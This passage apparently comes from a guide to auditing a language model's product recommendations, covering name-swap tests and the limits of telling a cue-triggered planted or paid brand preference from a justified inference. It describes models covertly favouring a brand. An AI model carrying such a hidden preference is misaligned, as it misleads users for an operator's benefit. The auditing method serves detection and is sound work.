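A standing preference cannot by itself explain why the cue changed the log-odds, but it can exist alongside any of the other causes. The effects in the table can also add up. In the worked example, the model responded to the runner's need and also favoured brand A's name, so the auditor should report the size of each effect instead of choosing one explanation.

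If the auditor exchanges only the names in the name-swap test, a seller's claim, such as being a best seller, stays with the product description, and its effect looks like part of the attribute effect. Step 6 separates the claim's effect from that of the sweat resistance.

The tests do not separate a useful response from a stereotype very well. The model infers something about the user in both cases, so the auditor still has to judge whether the user's words justified the inference. An outside auditor also cannot remove instructions that only the operator can see, and so cannot tell a paid preference that depends on the cue from one stored in the model.

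A planted preference could also respond to a cue that the auditor never tried. And if the name effect remains after every step, the model may be using information about brand A that the product page leaves out, such as how well its headphones hold up in rain. The auditor can add rain test results to both descriptions, but no description can cover everything in a brand's reputation, which also includes things like repairs and comfort.
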